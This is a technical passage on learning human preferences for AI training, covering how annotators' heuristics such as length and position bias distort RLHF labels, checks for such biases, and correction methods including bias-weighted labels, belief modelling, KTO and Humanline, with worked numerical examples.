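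What an observer can infer from the choices of someone who is still learning also depends on what the observer assumes about that person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that an observer who assumes only that the person's average loss shrinks towards zero can do well by treating the person's latest action as the best one. But for any method of estimating the full reward, there is some learner for whom the total error keeps growing in proportion to the time observed. If someone settles on noodles, for example, the observer can tell that noodles are best for them, but not by how much. If the person's choices instead approach a Boltzmann-rational policy with a known β, the observer can estimate the differences in reward from the frequency of each action.

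In RLHF, training a model on the inferred reward can make an error worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents an imperfect reward as a mixture of real acceptability $q$ and an irrelevant feature $s$:

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Suppose α = 0.6. A plain answer with $q = 0.8$ and $s = 0.2$ scores 0.56, while a polished answer with $q = 0.5$ and $s = 0.9$ scores 0.66. Training towards this reward favours the polished answer and lowers the chance of an acceptable one from 80% to 50%. If polished answers were usually also better in the original comparisons, the reward would still have predicted people's choices well. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly concludes from research on reward models that high accuracy on familiar data does not ensure good results after training.

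### A procedure for testing a human model

A modeller can estimate how much damage a wrong model of the chooser does in a particular case by simulating people whose rewards are known and trying to recover those rewards. The modeller first writes each candidate heuristic as a program that makes about as many choices as the real people will, with about as much random error. For the householder, one simulated chooser knows the odds and keeps her limit for flood insurance at 600. Another judges by recall, and her limits in successive years are 600, 402 and 301. If no simulated chooser reproduces the main patterns in the real choices, the list of heuristics is missing something important and the modeller should stop here.

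The second step is to fit every human model to every simulated dataset, including data from choosers the model does not describe. The table shows the weights from least-squares fits of three models to the limits in those three years. The model in the last column has the wrong half-life for the extra ease of recall, two years instead of one.

| Simulated chooser | True weight | Model in which she knows the odds | Recall model | Recall model with slow forgetting |
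|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds | 3 | 3.00 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| Judges by recall | 1 | 2.17 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

If a model cannot recover the reward of a simulated chooser that behaves as the model assumes, it is not ready for real data. The modeller should then simulate many more choices to see whether the error shrinks. If it does, the real study needs more data, and if not, it needs a different kind of data.

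The third step is to examine the errors when the model does not match the chooser. For the chooser who judges by recall, leaving out recall more than doubles the weight, while getting the rate of forgetting wrong changes it by only 11%. This agrees with what Chan and colleagues found about approximate models. For the chooser who knows the odds, both recall models are badly wrong, but the modeller would notice because those models predict a falling limit, while the chooser's limit stays at 600.

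The modeller should stop if a model fits well but recovers the wrong reward, because real data would not reveal the error. To find such cases, the modeller should include choosers that none of the models describe. For example, a chooser might know the odds but dread floods less over time, so that her weight falls from 3 to about 2 and then to 1.5. The recall model would fit her limits perfectly but estimate her weight as 1 throughout. The modeller should also stop if a model's errors are larger than those of a reasonable guess made without data.

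The fourth step is to test the models on cases where the heuristics lead to different choices. If the modeller states a probability of 1% just after a flood and both choosers accept it, the one who judges by recall will pay up to 200 and the one who dreads floods up to 600. Ordinary records may contain few choices like this, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) recommends targeted interventions to make up for the limits of observational data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) applies the idea to chatbot answers by comparing versions that differ in one superficial feature, and reports that the preference model disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of these comparisons. A modeller should reject a human model that predicts ordinary choices well but fails these tests, and should stop if no practical test can distinguish between explanations that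 imply different rewards.

An error in the reward matters only if it changes what the assistant does, so the last step is to compare the assistant's decisions under each remaining reward. Fire insurance is worth 100 to the chooser who judges by recall. Its estimated value is 217 under the model in which she knows the odds, 89 under the model with slow forgetting, and 100 under the third. Under all three, the assistant would buy the insurance at 80 and refuse it at 250. At 150, it would buy only under the first model, and she would lose 50. The model with slow forgetting leads to a mistake only at prices between 89 and 100, so it can never lose her more than 11 on this decision.

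Chan and colleagues' driving results also show that a large error in an estimated reward can cause only a small loss. For drivers who planned seven steps ahead, the estimated reward had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to the true one, where 1 would mean the same direction. Acting on it still achieved a normalised return of 0.86. For drivers who planned three steps ahead, the estimated reward was almost exactly right, and acting on it achieved 0.94. Hong and colleagues point out that small errors can also cause large losses, because some environments greatly amplify them. The modeller should therefore compare the decisions that the remaining rewards recommend in the situations where the assistant will be used. If those decisions differ, and the wrong one could lose the householder more than she can accept, the assistant should leave the decision to her.

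## Checking human feedback for heuristic judgements

Developers who train a chatbot on many thousands of comparisons cannot go back to the annotators about each one, so before training they have to check how far the annotators' choices come from careful evaluation rather than shortcuts.

An annotator in RLHF usually reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Some projects ask for a rating instead, often from 0 to 100. The guidelines name qualities such as helpfulness or harmlessness. These can take minutes to judge, since one wrong clause may spoil a confident paragraph of tax advice. As Xing points out, people with limited time attend to features that are easy to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence. An answer's position on the screen is even easier to notice.

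### How much surface cues matter

Length is the easiest of these cues to measure. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models as judges, people chose the longer of two answers in 60.2% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model based on length alone would give the longer answer a reward advantage of $\ln(0.602/0.398) = 0.41$. But longer answers often contain more useful material, so some or all of that advantage may reflect quality.

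The effects of length and quality on annotators' choices can be almost impossible to separate. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer answer was also the better one 99.3% of the time. Human annotators picked the better answer in only 66.9% of comparisons, far less often than if they had always picked the longer one. They therefore did not judge by length alone, but these data cannot show how much weight they gave it. In a follow-up, researchers reversed which answer in each pair was longer, and 12 annotators made 300 further judgements on pairs they had seen before. This still does not isolate the effect of length, because a longer version may contain better analysis, and rewriting an answer to reach a target length can change its quality in other ways.

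Other data suggest that people do not simply reward length. Annotators for *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, tended to prefer the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was large. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that chosen answers were slightly longer and slightly more positive in tone than rejected ones, but that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence. A small average effect can still decide comparisons between answers of similar quality.

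Xing does not measure the effects of fluency or confidence on annotators. Confidence is particularly hard to isolate, because changing "may" to "will" makes an answer sound more confident and also changes what it claims.

The evidence for a position effect in people is weak. *Cheems* found no significant preference for either position. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second answer almost exactly 50% of the time in data with randomised positions. This result is informative only if the annotators saw the answers in the randomised order, because shuffling the answers after the vote would produce about 50% however the annotators chose.

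Replacing people with language models could make both problems worse. One model in the same study preferred the second answer over 60% of the time. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favored the first instead. They chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. They also chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, more often than people did.

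### Repeating items and swapping their order

The simplest check is to give annotators some items twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, and recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items. At least 20 other items should separate the repeats, so that people do not just remember their answer. For a project with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add \$250 to a budget of \$5,000.

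They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If someone gives the same answer on 80% of 20 repeats, the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 98%. This is precise enough to distinguish the person from someone who guesses, but not to rank annotators by reliability.

Some disagreement is normal even for a careful annotator. A person who chooses A with probability $p$ makes the same choice twice with probability

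$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If A is better by 1 and β = 1, the person chooses A with probability $p$ = 0.73 and repeats their choice only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who guesses. The repeated items should therefore include some pairs with a clear difference in quality.

An annotator who uses a shortcut consistently will easily pass this check. The table shows how often four imaginary annotators would choose the same answer on both occasions. In the last column, a developer has padded the shorter answer until it is longer than the other, without affecting its quality.

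| Annotator | Same order | Order swapped | Same order, shorter answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges quality, and one answer is better by 3 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 100% | 100% | 0% |

An annotator who always picks the longer answer looks more reliable than one who judges quality, because the choices are more consistent. Developers can detect this shortcut by changing the lengths of the answers and checking whether the annotator's choices change too. To detect other shortcuts, they need to change the cue that each one depends on.

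Swapping the order of the answers also gives an estimate of the size of a position effect. Suppose that coming first adds $\eta$ to the log odds of choosing an answer, and that $d$ is the log odds of choosing A without this effect. The log odds of choosing A are then $d + \eta$ when A comes first and $d - \eta$ when it comes second. If people choose A 70% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, the log odds are 0.85 and 0.20. Half their sum gives $d = 0.52$, and half their difference gives $\eta = 0.32$. This separates the position effect from everything else, but $d$ still combines the difference in reward with the attention people gave it.

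Comparing an annotator's ratings of two wordings of the same item tests whether the annotator responds to its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such pairs in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of harmfulness ratings that people in the United States gave to prompts. For three pairs they considered equivalent, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

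Three pairs is a small sample, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. In one pair, only one prompt asks for "detailed steps", which could be a good reason to rate it differently.

### Answers without a settled preference

Inconsistent answers may mean that a person had no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on a 1964 study by Converse, who asked people about the same political issues at different times and found that many gave essentially random answers. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so their answer depends on its wording or context.

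Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases from PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, in which an annotator had given the same answer ratings at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the 14 was a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which an annotator rated 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which quality the annotator had in mind.

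These labels are interpretations. The researchers labelled all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but a criterion for that label was the lack of any plausible basis for a preference. Someone who understood the rating scale differently each time could have produced the same numbers.

The 44 cases also don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for disagreement. In their main analysis of PRISM, 19.9% of 683 similar pairs differed by at least 15 points. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs did, so the rate seems to depend heavily on which pairs the analysis includes.

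When annotators have no preference between two responses, their choices do little harm if they are random. If nobody prefers one greeting to another and annotators pick at random, the reward model correctly learns that the two are equally good. Their choices do harm when they all rely on the same cue. If they all choose the longer greeting, for example, the reward model learns to value length even though none of them preferred that greeting.

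Some annotators have stable preferences but answer a different question from the one they were asked. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both could pass every consistency check, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing some annotators about how they interpret the criteria.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

If a few people produce most of the inconsistent ratings, a developer might exclude all of their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from *PluriHarms* reverses the majority's harmful-or-harmless label on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, so removing the less consistent annotators makes the labels stricter.

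They did not measure inconsistency here by repeating items. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme}}{\text{variance expected for prompts drawn at random from all their ratings}}$$

Suppose an annotator rates five privacy prompts, from looking up a neighbour's job to publishing someone's medical records, at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If the annotator's ratings vary about as much across all topics, the ratio is close to 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But the annotator may have ranked the prompts sensibly. Someone who rated all five at 90 would score 0, the best possible result. The measure can therefore penalise annotators for distinguishing between prompts on the same topic.

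The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, the majority changed on 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Using a random half would also change the majority on some borderline prompts, so a fair test would compare the more consistent half with random halves.

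The result shows that labels can depend a good deal on who provides them. It gives no reason to think the stricter labels are more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve a reward model. The annotators were rating prompts, and filtering might affect comparisons between answers differently.

They also found that differences between themes accounted for 4.5 times as much of the variance in the inconsistency score as differences between annotators, and that annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of it. Developers may therefore find it more productive to look for topics that produce unstable ratings than for unreliable people.

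### Drift within a session

An annotator who judges answers carefully in the morning may rely on their length by the end of the day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for a related kind of drift, in which distressing work gradually makes raters prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. This drift is a hypothesis, which they did not test on people. Their planned pilot study would examine only the outputs of three versions of a language model, so it could not show whether raters had changed.

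The audit would need timestamps and the topic of each prompt, and ideally a code identifying each rater. If the hypothesis is right, raters' preferences should shift with time on the task, especially on sensitive topics, and raters under the same conditions may shift together. If the strain comes from earlier safety work, the shift should depend on raters' previous assignments. If it comes from the comparisons themselves, the shift should grow within a session as the recent share of distressing prompts rises. The hypothesis would lose support if the shift disappeared after controlling for changes in topics, guidelines and the models being compared.

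A developer could check whether annotators rely more on length as a session goes on by putting the items in random order and comparing how often people choose the longer answer early and late in the session. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 65%, the developer would need about 375 comparisons from each part, probably combined from many sessions. A change would not prove that people were tired, since annotators may also learn what the guidelines mean as they go. Repeating some clear-cut items late in the session would help to distinguish fatigue from learning, because only fatigue should make people worse at them.

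### When comparisons do not fit a single ranking

Comparisons can also conflict with one another. If every answer has one reward and the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the log odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero, because

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

Xing gives an example where this fails and the fitted model ranks the wrong answer first. The true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The observed log odds are $e$ for A over B, $e$ for A over C and $5e$ for B over C, where $e$ is a small positive number. This could happen if most people overlook what makes A better but easily see why B is better than C. The log odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to $e + 5e - e = 5e$. Any set of rewards would make this sum zero, so none can reproduce all three comparisons.

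Every majority is correct, so a developer who checked the pairs one at a time would find nothing wrong. The Bradley-Terry model nevertheless has to give each answer a single reward. When $e$ is small and annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the fit comes close to minimising

$$(r_A-r_B-e)^2+(r_A-r_C-e)^2+(r_B-r_C-5e)^2$$

Only differences matter, so we can set $r_C = 0$. The minimum then satisfies $2r_A - r_B = 2e$ and $2r_B - r_A = 4e$, which gives $r_A = 8e/3$ and $r_B = 10e/3$. The model ranks B first, although A is better and most people prefer A to B.

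When annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their total wins. The table shows these totals for $e = 0.4$ and 100 comparisons of each pair.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | | 88 | 128 |
| C | 40 | 12 | | 52 |

B loses to A but makes up for it with an easy win over C, however many labels the developer collects.

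Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic share, which is the fraction of the squared log odds that no set of scores can reproduce, was 4.2%. Chance alone creates some loops, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and the probability under that model of a share at least as large as the observed one was 0.008.

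This is fairly good evidence that a single score per model does not fully explain the votes, but the departure is small. The result also depends on how ties are counted, and ties made up 31% of the original votes. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, the probability rose to 0.06.

The loops could arise without limited attention or any other shortcut, because combining the votes of people who each have a consistent ranking can produce them. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Combining different prompts can have the same effect, because one model may be better at code and another at poetry. Xing acknowledges that the Arena votes combine both people and prompts.

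A developer can avoid this ambiguity by asking one annotator to compare all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt. Three comparisons have eight possible results, and two of them are loops, so an annotator who guesses at random will produce a loop about a quarter of the time. An annotator who comes close to that rate on answers of clearly different quality is probably not evaluating them.

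Passing the cycle test does not rule out a shortcut either. If annotators add a fixed bonus to each answer according to its length, the bonuses cancel around every loop just as rewards do. The Bradley-Terry model then fits perfectly and includes the bonus in the reward. The cycle test detects cues whose influence varies between comparisons, so a test that changes the length of the answers is still needed.

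### Choices that people do not recognise as their own

Like the shoppers who compared identical stockings, annotators may not know why they chose as they did. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how far their explanations can be trusted. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers, and on some trials had to explain their choice on a separate page. On four of each person's trials, this page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected.

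Participants explicitly objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors.

The result is a further reason to distrust the explanations people give after choosing. It does not show that they used a heuristic to make the original choice, because the swap came afterwards. A person could compare two answers carefully and then fail to notice that the one presented as their choice was the other answer, particularly when the page no longer shows both. Some participants may have noticed the swap but assumed they had clicked the wrong button. Nine who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end.

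The explanations suggest that some choices were based on the content. In 69 of the 200 trials (34.5%), people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, even though they were looking at the other one. In 42, their reasons fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 their comments were too vague to fit either. Language models did the initial classification, and Wu notes that having people check a sample would make it more reliable.

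Choice blindness does not corrupt labels in ordinary annotation, because the computer records the choice before anyone could swap it. Showing people the same pair again later would test more directly whether their first choice was stable.

### Why reward-model accuracy is a poor check

Developers often judge a reward model by how accurately it predicts human choices held out of training. To test whether this measure reveals bad labels, Wu randomly flipped some of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were flipped, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. It fell to chance, a drop of 17.4 points, only at 50%, when the labels no longer contained any information.

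Accuracy falls so little because random flips, like shifts that are equally likely in either direction, shrink the differences between rewards without reversing them. Flipping 30% of the labels cuts a 73% majority for A to 59%, and the inferred reward difference from 1 to 0.37. In a real reward model, the weaker signal changes some rankings. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller of Wu's two models ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right.

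Errors on close comparisons did more damage than errors on clear ones. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in reward, the model changed its ranking of 40% of the test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the largest differences changed its ranking of only 23%. Annotators who use a shortcut mainly when they cannot decide would make their errors on close comparisons, where they do more damage.

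Unreliable labels can also make a reward model score longer answers higher. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were flipped at random. High rewards for long answers are therefore weak evidence that the annotators preferred long answers.

Accuracy is even less useful for detecting a shortcut that annotators share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that test labels from the same group of raters contain the same bias as the training labels. If annotators favour longer answers in both sets of comparisons, learning to reward length will raise the model's measured accuracy.

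## Correcting for heuristic judgements in human feedback

Suppose a developer finds that annotators often choose the longer answer when the shorter one is better. If the developer can identify the suspect labels, it can give them less weight in training. If the developer knows how the annotators' judgement went wrong, it can model the distortion and infer what the annotators actually prefer. Otherwise, the developer has to change what annotators see, do or report. Collecting new data usually costs more than reanalysing old data, but new data can contain information that the old labels lack.

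### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter and colleagues use a language model as a judge. It reads the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Each label then gets its own rationality parameter:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

The threshold θ is the value of $D$ at which β equals one half, and $k$ sets how sharply β falls around it. With $k = 10$ and θ = 0.5, a label with $D = 0.1$ has a β of 0.98 and a label with $D = 0.9$ has a β of 0.02. On the larger of their two datasets, Horter and colleagues used $k = 30$ and θ = 0.4, which makes β nearly a step function, falling from 0.95 at $D = 0.3$ to 0.05 at $D = 0.5$.

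This β depends on which answer the annotator chose, so it can differ between two labels on the same question. A fixed β is the same for both labels and cannot correct a reversed ranking. Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. The table shows the difference in reward that best fits these four labels when $k = 10$ and θ = 0.5.

| The judge's estimates | β for the sound label | β for each biased label | Inferred advantage of the correct answer |
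|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, β fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | −1.1 |
| Recognises the bias (0.1 for the sound label, 0.9 for the others) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| Cannot tell (0.5 for every label) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 |
| Gets it backwards (0.9 for the sound label, 0.1 for the others) | 0.02 | 0.98 | −5.8 |

If the judge recognises the bias, one sound label outweighs three biased ones and would outweigh as many as 54. The learned ranking therefore depends much more on the judge than on how many annotators chose each answer.

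Horter and colleagues also tried a β that depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias. All labels on a question then have the same β, so the ranking should stay wrong. On the smaller dataset, 9.4% of the trained model's answers were correct with this version, compared with 9.9% when β was fixed at 1 and 54.6% when β depended on the chosen answer.

The larger dataset has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. With three biased labels for every sound one, the model trained with the variable β answered 67.6% of test questions correctly. The model answered under 2% correctly when trained with a fixed β, and 42.4% before this training. With the variable β, its accuracy fell to 53.5% when there were five biased labels for every sound one, and rose to 82.7% when there were equal numbers.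 The training did not significantly change the model's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness.

These results come from favourable conditions. Horter and colleagues simulated the biased labels, and the questions had known answers, unlike many requests to a chatbot. The gains also depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed β for the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically backwards, and reversed its estimates there. A developer who skipped this step could make the labels worse, as in the last row of the table.

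The method mostly discards biased labels and relies on the sound ones. Even a good judge does not recover the preference behind a biased label. If every annotator had chosen the longer answer, no label would favour the shorter one, and a low β would only make the model learn the wrong preference less strongly.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly said risks paternalism. They answer that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long found that people choose less rationally, and that a language model should not simply inherit shortcuts that help people save effort. This defence is good when the annotator has made an error in probability that anyone can check, but weaker for advice about flood insurance. If a householder chooses the answer recommending expensive cover, the judge cannot tell from that choice whether she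 overestimates the risk of a flood or dreads one. Down-weighting therefore suits existing data in which some labels are sound and the bias is visible in the chosen answer.

### Modelling what annotators believe

If annotators hold a false belief, a developer who knew what it was could still use all their labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* examines annotators' beliefs about what the system being trained will be able to do. Its main example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road. An annotator who sees a clip of the car driving well along the cliff may prefer that road because they assume the trained car will drive equally well.

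Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, falling off is worth −90, and the long road is worth 5. If the car falls with probability $p$, the cliff road is worth $10 - 100p$, so it is better only when $p$ is below 5%. An annotator who expects a 1% chance of falling values the cliff road at 9 and prefers it. If the trained car would fall 20% of the time, the cliff road is worth −10. The annotator wants the right things and has compared the options correctly for a 1% risk, but training on the label still teaches the car to take the dangerous road.

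The paper's belief-based model keeps the Boltzmann formula but calculates the value of each action from the behaviour the annotator expects to follow it. The usual models either add up the rewards in the clip or assume the car will act optimally afterwards. In a simple setting with noiseless preferences, the paper proves that if an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected total reward, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, an error of 1 could therefore reduce expected total reward by as much as 20.

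The researchers then simulated annotators who misjudged an agent's ability. The agent crossed a grid with cliffs and took a random action a fixed share of the time. The table shows the average total reward after training.

| Share of random actions the annotators assume | Real share 0% | Real share 10% | Real share 30% | Real share 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
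| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. But when the agent took 10% of its actions at random, annotators who assumed it never acted randomly produced a better agent than those who knew the truth. For the agents that acted randomly more often, accurate beliefs beat that assumption by only 0.37 and 1.09 points. The experiment broadly supports the theory but does not show that accurate beliefs always help.

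To test whether real people's beliefs affect their labels, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded inattentive participants and balanced the groups.

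People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good drive ($p$ = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, seeing one memorable crash seems to have affected these labels much as a recent flood might affect the householder's decision about insurance.

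The belief-based model does not specify what annotators believe, and developers cannot infer both the beliefs and the reward from the comparisons. The paper therefore recommends making annotators' beliefs more accurate. Developers can tell annotators about the system's known limitations, or collect labels in rounds and show examples of the current system's behaviour before each round. The examples have to be representative, because a developer who hid the failures would be manipulating the annotators. It would also make sense to state how often the system fails, since people may remember one dramatic failure better than many uneventful successes.

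This remedy is most useful for systems that carry out long tasks, where the value of a step depends on what the system does next. An annotator who compares two finished chatbot answers has less need to predict the system's later behaviour.

### Does KTO correct a bias or reproduce it?

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) draws on prospect theory, in which people value outcomes relative to a reference point and are more sensitive to losses than to gains. In the classic experiments with money, the typical person counted a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. The paper's method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains a language model directly on answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it needs neither pairs of answers nor a separate reward model.

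For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, KTO measures how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π gives the probabilities of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ those of the model it started from. The value of the answer is then

$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(b(r-z_0)) & \text{if people marked it as good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(b(z_0-r)) & \text{if they marked it as bad}\end{cases}$$

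where σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the model's own answers, and $b$ controls how quickly the value levels off. (The paper calls it β, but it is not the rationality parameter.) Training maximises the total value, which makes good answers more likely and bad ones less likely.

Suppose an answer benefits half its readers by 10 and misleads the other half, harming them by 6. Its average value is 2. A loss-averse annotator who weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains values it at $0.5\times 10 - 0.5\times 2.25\times 6 = -1.75$ and marks it as bad. A human model that corrects for loss aversion would allow for the possibility that the answer might still do more good than harm. A system that maximised value as the annotator perceives it would produce the answer less often.

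KTO is designed to maximise perceived value. It takes the marks as given and does not estimate and remove any annotator's loss aversion. This is appropriate if loss aversion is part of what people want, but if it is an error, such an objective reproduces it.

By default, however, KTO has no loss aversion, because $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ both equal 1. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They suggest giving the bad examples more weight when avoiding harm matters more, such as when preventing toxic output. Developers therefore choose these weights to suit the task, without measuring annotators' loss aversion.

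The value function is flat at both ends, so a mark has little effect if it conflicts strongly with what the model has already learned. With $b = 0.1$, a mark on an answer whose $r$ is 50 away from the reference point has about one thirty-eighth of the influence of a mark at the reference point. This protects the model from accidental mislabelling. But if training has already made a fluent, false answer much more likely, a careful annotator's mark against it may also have little effect.

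KTO also favours the majority when marks conflict. Ethayarajh and colleagues compare it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B, but the starting model is three times as likely to produce B. With a penalty strength of 1, DPO's best solution has odds of $\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac13 = 0.5$ for A against B, so the trained model still produces B more often. KTO with equal weights pushes the model towards A. This helps if the minority made random mistakes, but if three out of four annotators used a shortcut, the model learns their error. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that always favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

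Calculating KTO's reference point, $z_0$, exactly would be slow, so KTO estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same small batch. This estimate is biased. Ethayarajh and colleagues remark that a person's reference point would also be biased, because of the availability heuristic: the answers they had judged recently would come to mind most easily. The comparison is plausible, but the researchers did not measure people's reference points or show that the two biases are alike.

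KTO often works well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model solved 53.5% when trained with KTO and 40.0% when trained with DPO. These problems have right answers, so the gain is not evidence that KTO represents how people value text. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the value function for money is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

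KTO leaves out the other half of prospect theory, the distortion of probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, add it to KTO, DPO and the reinforcement-learning method GRPO. In their illustration, people treat a 20% chance of winning \$100 as if it were 30%, and a 60% chance of winning \$50 as if it were 50%. Liu and colleagues argue that a model will be most useful to people if its training examples reflect the probabilities people perceive, so they reproduce the distortion deliberately. They assume that it has the same shape for text as for money, because it is hard to measure how people perceive the probabilities of all possible texts.

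Their method let models trained on a fixed set of good-quality answers match models trained on freshly generated ones, and ran up to six times faster. It also allowed much less frequent sampling on mathematical reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answers and human perception should hardly matter, which suggests that some of the benefit may come from more stable training. Developers who have many good-or-bad ratings but few paired comparisons have a good reason to use KTO, but neither KTO nor its successor will remove a preference for long answers from those ratings.

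### Asking for probabilities separately

A developer who can still change the questions could ask annotators what they believe as well as what they prefer. Suppose that answer A gives more detailed tax advice than answer B but depends on a claim that may be false. If the claim is true, A is better by 3, and if it is false, A is worse by 7. An annotator who is impressed by A's confident tone puts the chance that the claim is false at 10%. For this annotator, A is better by

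$$0.9\times 3 - 0.1\times 7 = 2$$

An ordinary comparison would record only that the annotator chose A. The developer could also ask how likely the claim is to be false, and which answer would be better, and by how much, in each case. A fact-checker can then replace the annotator's probability. If 40% of such claims turn out to be false, A's average advantage becomes $0.6\times 3 - 0.4\times 7 = -1$, so B is better. This corrects the annotator's mistaken estimate but keeps their view of how bad false advice would be, which would have been lost if the developer had down-weighted the label.

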